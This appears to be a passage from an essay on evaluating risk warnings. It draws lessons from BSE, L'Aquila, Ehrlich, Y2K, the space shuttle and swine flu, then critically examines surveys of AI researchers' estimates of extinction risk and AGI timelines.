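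The comparison with scrapie was already becoming less convincing, because from 1990 vets found BSE in domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people as a fatal brain disease called variant CJD.

The reassurances also weakened the precautions. In 1990 slaughterhouse inspectors asked that workers take the meat off a cow's head before opening the skull, to keep brain tissue from contaminating the meat. Civil servants talked ministers out of this cheap measure because it would "fuel debate on BSE generally". Slaughterhouses had heard there was probably no danger, and unannounced visits in 1995 found 48% of them breaking the rules on removing risky tissue.

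The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying, because ministers and officials had believed that the risk to people was remote. They were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", and the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. Elsewhere in its report, it described an approach to public information "whose object was sedation". Some statements that beef was safe were true only if slaughterhouses followed the rules, and the inquiry criticised officials for not saying so.

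Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find the verdict too kind. The ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers, and in 1988 the minister refused to pay for the slaughter of visibly sick cattle, partly because doing so would hurt exports. The minister's sincerity hardly mattered to a listener in 1990, because a minister so anxious to prevent alarm would probably have called beef safe whether or not it was. The statement therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

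The most alarming forecasts were also wrong. In 1999 a leading researcher thought there might be no more than another 100 cases of variant CJD, or as many as a million. Another forecast, recalled in Prospect, was of up to 136,000 deaths, which some people at the time considered good news. Roy Anderson, the epidemiologist interviewed there, says nobody knew how infectious the material was or how long the disease took to appear, and that "in a normal world we wouldn't have published". Britain's CJD surveillance unit, NCJDRSU (2025), had counted 178 definite or probable cases by the end of 2023, near the bottom of the 1999 range. Someone who concluded in 1996 that the reassurers had been wrong, and therefore believed the highest forecast, would have overestimated the number of cases by a factor of more than 5,000.

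### L'Aquila

In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A government commission of scientists met there on 31 March to discuss the tremors. That day Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

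The claim about energy was bad science. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, roughly the strongest of the earlier tremors, so the small ones had relieved almost none of the strain. A run of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though still improbable on any given day. "A large earthquake is unlikely" would therefore have been a reasonable forecast, even though one then struck. "There is no danger" went further, and this mattered because some families had a habit of spending the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that the reassurance had persuaded them to stay inside. A night in the car is a small enough inconvenience that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly earthquake can justify it.

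In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecution had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring the public, although many reports abroad said that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

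Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, had been warning of a damaging earthquake, and the authorities had ordered him to stop alarming people. But his best-known alarm, about a week before the disaster, was reportedly for Sulmona, a town some 50 kilometres away. Seismologists have not found radon to be a reliable predictor of earthquakes, and this earthquake does not show that it is, since it struck at a different place and time.

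### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by announcing that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had specialised in butterflies, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed several million people, so his forecast was too high by a factor of dozens.

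Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would keep growing fast, but he was wrong about food. Plant breeders led by Norman Borlaug had already developed wheat that yielded far more grain, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich's error fits Cowen's complaint that it is easier to describe how something might break than how a society will adapt.

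People whose warnings do not come true often reply that the warning prevented the harm. Ehrlich could not fairly say this, because he had written that no programme could prevent it. Decades later he maintained that his book had been too optimistic about the future. Still, his forecast gave a date and a rough number, so anyone could check it, unlike most statements about AI and extinction.

### The year 2000 bug

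A warning that people acted on is harder to judge. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so "00" could mean 1900. In 2000, a program that used subtraction to work out the age of someone born in 1960 would get −60. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control could fail on 1 January 2000. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and the day passed with only minor faults.

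A quiet New Year was likely if the Y2K danger was real and the repairs worked, but also if the danger was never serious. If the chance of a quiet day was 90% in the first case and 99% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 0.91, so the outcome is almost no evidence for or against the warning.

Engineers who set computers' clocks forward to 2000 during testing saw programs fail, so the Y2K bug was real. But countries that had prepared much less than the United States, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, and sceptics conclude that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. The comparison is imperfect because those countries relied less on computers and had bought some software that its makers had already repaired. Still, if the bug could have brought down a whole society, the least prepared countries should have suffered visibly. The predictions of collapse were therefore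 probably wrong, although the more modest warning that a lot of software would give wrong answers was correct.

A heeded warning is easier to judge when scientists can measure the cause of the harm separately from the harm. In the 1980s they found that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and scientists later measured the ozone layer beginning to recover. Few people regard that warning as a false alarm, although the worst of the harm never came. For AI, the equivalent would be to catch systems attempting dangerous behaviour in tests, before anyone acts to prevent the harm it could cause.

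### Two estimates for the space shuttle

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times, so we can check probability estimates against its record better than we could against a single event. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

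NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68. If each flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the probability of exactly two losses is:

9,045 × p² × (1 − p)¹³³

where 9,045 is the number of ways to choose two flights out of 135. This gives 24% if p is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if p is 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore about 260,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

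That comparison is biased toward the engineers, because Feynman interviewed them after the accident, when they already knew of one loss. It is fairer to count only the 110 flights after Challenger, one of which ended in a loss. The ratio is then about 335, which is still very large by the standards of expert testimony. NASA had redesigned the faulty part by then, so those flights were probably safer than the ones the engineers had in mind.

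Evidence from before the accident also supported the engineers' figure. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which treated a safety requirement as an estimate of the actual risk.

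Managers also treated survival as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials said this left "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. An AI company can make the same mistake if it treats several releases without disaster as proof of safety when those models did things it neither expected nor understood.

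Engineers disagreed with one another about the shuttle's risks, so the case does not simply show that engineers are right and managers wrong. For the main engines alone, NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. If any engine failure would have destroyed the shuttle, the chance of that record was 64% at a risk of 1 in 300, 99% at 1 in 10,000 and only 7% at 2 in 100. The record is therefore some evidence against the consultant's higher figure, but it barely helps to decide between the two groups of engineers. The managers' confidence fits the "certainty trough", the claim that committed users who did not build a technology trust it most, but the manufacturer's engineers were also confident, and they had built the engines.

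### Counting true and false alarms

Individual cases can't show how often warnings are right, so some researchers have tried to count how many were. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur followed up 31 public warnings, made from 1948 to 1971, about the health risks of technology. Mazur took the list from an earlier researcher, so he did not choose the cases by their outcomes. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

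Unlike Clarke and Eddy's checklist, this list can show which features distinguish true warnings from mistaken ones, because it includes both. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were more reliable than those made amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These patterns are weak guides, since they come from 31 cases, and one of the period's most influential warnings, about the pesticide DDT, came from Rachel Carson, who was writing as a journalist. Still, they suggest trusting a published experiment on AI more than an open letter.

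In a larger study for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm leading to needless regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts, but most of the cases came from a few books, several of them by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had used the same two conditions in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

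| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were American warning labels on saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precautions.

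Their count supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. Only 32 of the 88 cases ended with a clear verdict of real or false, and four of those 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. The rules also leave out every mistaken warning that governments ignored, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. This makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but a listener who wants to know how often warnings are wrong should count those warnings too. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would make 15 false out of 43, or 35%, not far from Mazur's 42%. The 35% is somewhat too high, because one of the 11 alarms was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

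The standard of proof is also uneven. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study calls risks "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' cautious assumptions as measurements. The list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally regard as safe. Researchers also disagree about individual cases. The review of Mazur's book describes a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call it unsettled. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms would remain a small minority. The study does establish that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since by its count at least 28 of the 88 entries were real dangers.

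### A false alarm can be a sound decision

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. Leading experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole American population, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

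Whether Ford was wrong to act depends on the odds at the time. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. A precaution pays when p > C/L, so if the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 1.9% to 3.5%. Lawsuits and other expenses raised the final cost to about $225 million, and the threshold to between 3% and 6%. The experts had good reason to put the chance higher, since every new flu strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong.

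The officials handled later evidence less well. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. The officials reconsidered the programme and carried on. People who take an AI warning seriously could prepare early, as the officials did, and avoid their mistake by choosing precautions they can stop or reverse.

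### Hindsight and forgotten cases

Most famous cases are famous because of how they ended. Suppose officials issue 1,000 reassurances and ten prove disastrously wrong. Historians write about eight of those ten but only two of the other 990, because nothing happened in those cases. Their readers will think that four in five reassurances fail, when the true figure is one in a hundred. The same selection makes warnings look more reliable than they are. People remember ignored warnings that came true and forget most of those that did not, unless the forecaster was as prominent as Ehrlich.

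Health agencies' reassurances about the MMR vaccine were correct. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Health agencies around the world kept recommending the vaccine. Several large studies found no link, and ten of the study's 13 authors later withdrew their support for its interpretation of the findings. In Britain the agencies had to persuade a public that, according to the BSE Inquiry, had lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

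The two British reassurances rested on different evidence, though they may have sounded alike. A large study of vaccinated children could have revealed a link with autism if one existed. The agriculture ministry relied on a comparison with sheep and was slow to test it. An experiment to see whether feeding scrapie to cattle would give them BSE did not begin until 1996. Before either outcome was known, a listener could have noticed this difference by asking what research would have exposed the danger and whether anyone had done it.

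Knowing the outcome also makes it look more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. After the Challenger accident, the eroded seals looked like an unmistakable warning, but until then they had been one of many worries about a machine with hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it. The best protection against hindsight is to use estimates people wrote down beforehand, so NASA's 1985 claims about crewed flight are stronger evidence than anyone's memory of having been worried.

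### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these cases involved a technology that might act on its own or improve itself. Most also involved something people could measure. Rocket engineers could count failures across thousands of launches, vets could test whether a disease passed between species, and Ehrlich's critics could look up the wheat harvest. The people who misjudged those risks survived and corrected themselves, often after great losses. Waiting to see who is right is reasonable when people can recover from a mistake, but not when the mistake would kill everyone.

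The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world is weaker evidence against new ones than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. But it is still some evidence. If new technologies often came close to destroying humanity, history should include technological disasters that killed a large share of the world's people, and it includes none.

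Atomic power is perhaps the closest parallel, since leading scientists disagreed about whether something unprecedented was possible at all. They had an answer within ten years of Rutherford's speech, but it is still unknown whether nuclear weapons will one day cause a catastrophe, more than eighty years after the first ones exploded.

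## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

The unusually firm views of Yudkowsky and Etzioni don't show what most AI researchers think. Surveys can, if the researchers who reply resemble those who don't and all understand the questions in the same way. In surveys published in 2026, the headline figures on serious harm from AI range from less than 0.1% to more than 60%, and much of that difference comes from the questions.

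### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, describes the latest one, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

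Journalists most often quote the question of how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 1,321 who answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

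Opinion probably moved much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People usually give probabilities in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from one round number to the next. Across the three versions of the question AI Impacts used in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If three in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps back to 5%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

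Answers to the three versions were also inconsistent. One version asks about the risk in general, one about the next 100 years, and one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to critics, gives the 2023 medians as 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely from that cause than from AI in general. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each answered only one version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

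Public debate often leaves out part of the survey question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the median researcher's view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers' answers also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. AI Impacts cannot separate the two outcomes, but it sees some evidence that extinction makes up a small part of the total, because some respondents wrote comments about other disasters.

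### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts also asks researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts separately asks when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. In 2024 the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

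These two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of a list of small, tidy problems when asked about "every task", but look for the job that would take longest to automate when asked about "every occupation".

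The gap was even larger in 2023, at 69 years. Sarma and colleagues report that figure in their review of AGI forecasting, but they describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "most human professions" as well as a typical human, a much easier standard that comes from a different survey. If specialists can mix up the definitions, readers of news reports are unlikely to know what the respondents were forecasting.

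A second framing effect comes from how researchers express their answers. AI Impacts asks half of them for the year by which an event will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and asks the other half for the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023:

| Machines can do | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median chance within a stated time |
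|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Researchers asked to name the year when AI will have an even chance of being able to do every task put it 20 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by a given year imply 40 years. AI Impacts averages across both groups, so a headline date such as 2047 falls between their estimates.

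Adamczewski also combined the task and occupation answers, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Averaging two conflicting answers doesn't show which one the researchers would keep if somebody pointed out the conflict, but it is fairer than quoting only the earlier date, which is what most press coverage of the surveys has done. A writer could use the same survey to say that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 or by 2098, depending on which answer they quoted.

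Estimates of extinction might be even more sensitive to framing. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, a median of 5% would become roughly 1 in 20 million.

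AI Impacts doubts that researchers would give much lower figures for the risk if asked for odds instead of percentages. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't, although they have had more time to notice how small some probabilities are. These are good reasons to think that most respondents did not mean a tiny number, but they don't show that the figures are stable across question formats. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random part of its next sample for odds.

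### The people who did not reply

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results are skewed by non-response bias. Suppose that 34 of every 100 invited researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and that they are twice as likely to reply as the other 66. They would then make up 51% of respondents, as they did in the survey, but the median among all invited researchers would be between 1% and 10%.

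AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents (about $50 each in 2023) and keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Critics had suspected that unconcerned researchers quit at the extinction questions, but 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the 2023 median would still have been 5%.

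The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Grace's team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. In 2023, those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Researchers who took part because they were worried about AI cannot have produced that figure.

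This check is less effective against bias in the other direction, from people who stay away because they think the topic is silly or harmful. AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined. Only 12 replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve answers can't show how common that motive is among nearly 18,000 non-respondents. The detailed checks also come from 2023, when 15% of those invited took part, and the response rate has since fallen by a third.

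A 10% response rate can produce a biased sample, even though, as AI Impacts points out, it is about normal for a survey with such a long mailing list. The group found that in 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of risk. These two biases partly offset each other, and both are probably small.

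In the reply, Grace also criticizes a rival survey for leaving out about 20% of its completed questionnaires. AI Impacts itself dropped 472 of its 2,052 responses (23%) in 2024 because those people should never have been invited. That was a good reason, but such a large share suggests that the mailing list contained many errors.

A survey with no protection against self-selection shows how large the effect might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The audience also differed from the AI Impacts sample in other ways, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference, though it probably explains a lot of it.

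Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws names. This might make the survey's forecast dates too late, since academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers in the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they miss all the progress of 2025 and most of 2026.

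Other critics object to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, and to the questions it asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat, and reports the complaint that this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Grace answers that this kind of survey is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any funder. Half the respondents also saw a question about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. These points reasonably answer the charge of rigging the result, but whoever writes a survey still decides which subject will make the headlines, as a rival survey with a very different headline shows.

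### A low worry and a high probability

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most. The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes, "Our survey suggests not". Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs.

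The 3% result is consistent with the AI Impacts median. Somebody who sees a 10% chance of disaster at some unknown date can still worry more about fake videos in the next election. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns among its own respondents in 2024. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3% figure is therefore evidence of researchers' priorities and almost no evidence of how likely they think extinction is. The survey that produced it also had a response rate of only 4%, so it is at least as open to non-response bias as the AI Impacts survey.

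Experts who are concerned about AI risk do not necessarily agree on a remedy. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which global speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

### Tracing a survey to its source

In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The figure matches the result of a survey by the technology news site Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes that survey in more detail. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October, and 54.9% wanted either to slow down (39.2%) or to suspend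 work temporarily (15.7%).

Even if the 103 people were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the survey could not establish that a majority of researchers want to slow down. "Stopping" also sounds more permanent than the temporary suspension that one in six respondents chose.

The same people were fairly hopeful, which the headline did not mention. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, against 29.1% who expected it to be bad. The largest group, 37.9%, thought the main danger of the next ten years was people misusing AI, and 20.4% chose AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is close to the AI Impacts result, but the sample is too small to add much weight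 to it.

### How a median hides disagreement

The median estimate of risk doesn't show how much researchers disagree. It would be 10% if every researcher said 10%, but also if 49% said zero, 2% said 10% and 49% said 90%.

The real answers fall between these extremes. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, as of December 2024, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, some as high as 100%. About three-quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1% or higher, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. All of that group should support the safety measure in the earlier example, which was worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 8,300. They would split over a measure that was worthwhile only above 5%.

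The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. A listener who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that a forecaster should average the probabilities from several timeline models. But this gives careless estimates the same weight as considered ones.

Averages of dates are even less useful. In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate for when every occupation would have a 50% chance of being automatable was about 784,000 years away, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Medians avoid that problem but can describe a view that hardly anybody holds. When Adamczewski plotted researchers' estimates of the chance of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100, the estimates clustered near zero and near certainty. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range that contains the middle half of answers. For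 full automation by 2048, that range ran from 1% to 60%.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel new questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute compares their answers with those of the general public. A panel can follow the same people over time, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. A change in AI Impacts' results may therefore mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied.

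In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8. It asked again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest, and three-quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their first answer. This panel may be unrepresentative too, since people willing to fill in a long questionnaire every month may be unusual.

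In wave 8, from April to May 2026, the panel forecast AGI under the demanding definition given earlier. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave the year in which this would happen if it happened at all, and the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the result as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", although the question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming they ever do.

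The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This treats the two medians as the answers of one typical expert, so it is approximate.)

The question is also about what panellists will say, which may differ from what AI can do. AGI could exist for years before most of them accept it, or they could accept it too early. Answers are even easier to misread when the question is what share of a panel will hold some view. A panellist who answers 25% may be certain that a quarter of colleagues will be wrong. That answer is a forecast of opinions, and it would be a mistake to report it as a 25% chance that the event will happen.

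### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9, from May to June 2026, asked about catastrophe in the sense defined earlier, the death of more than 10% of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe that AI directly causes:

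| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute calls this roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Each figure assumes a scenario, so none is the panel's overall estimate of the risk. A reader who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, ignoring anything in between, would estimate the risk by 2100 at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Much of the dispute about catastrophe is therefore about how quickly AI will advance.

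The comparison doesn't prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker governments or fiercer competition between companies, and experts may have included those dangers in their estimates. In their written reasons, though, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

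The experts think smaller disasters are more likely than a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about a study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, uses a third definition of "catastrophic", which is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level if nobody took further action, and that five would still have more than a 10% chance after cost-effective precautions.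 These probabilities are far higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, but they include much smaller harms. A million deaths is about 1/830 of the panel's threshold, and a financial loss alone can qualify.

The researchers warn against adding their 18 figures together. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were 18 descriptions of the same event, it would be 10%. The categories overlap, so the actual chance would be somewhere between these figures, but the study doesn't establish where. Many of the participants work on AI risk for a living. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk specialists at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among its participants.

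The 10% figures from AI Impacts and the panel also measure different things. The AI Impacts question includes disempowerment that kills nobody, and its general version has no deadline. The panel's question covers only mass death by 2100, assuming rapid progress. The match between the two figures is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either one.

### Evidence about opinion and evidence about AI

People often make claims about what AI researchers believe, and a good survey can show whether those claims are right. The AI Impacts results refute both the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously and the claim that most researchers expect it. Both claims are false whether the true median estimate of the risk is 3% or 10%.

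It is less certain how much these beliefs reveal about the danger. Researchers' intuitions about extinction fail both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis. The survey's timelines also give some reason for doubt, because the forecast date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier in each new survey. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise their forecasts in both directions, so a long run of changes in one direction would suggest that they respond too slowly to new evidence. But there have been only three changes, and three random changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

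Surveys of language models add little to this evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers, like the beliefs of people who follow Goldman's guru, provide little independent evidence.

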